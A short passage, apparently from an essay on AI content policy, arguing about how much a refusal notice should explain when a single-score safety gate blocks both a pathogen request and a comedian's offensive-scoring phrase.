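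The same difference applies to how much a notice should reveal. For a pathogen request, a provider has good reason to mention only the biological risk and the route to verified access. It should also limit appeals, because each one gives an attacker another chance to probe the gate. The provider would risk much less by telling the comedian which phrase scored as offensive, which setting caused the refusal and that the comedy site controls that setting. A single-score gate doesn't distinguish between the two users, so the provider must give both the detailed explanation or both the short notice.
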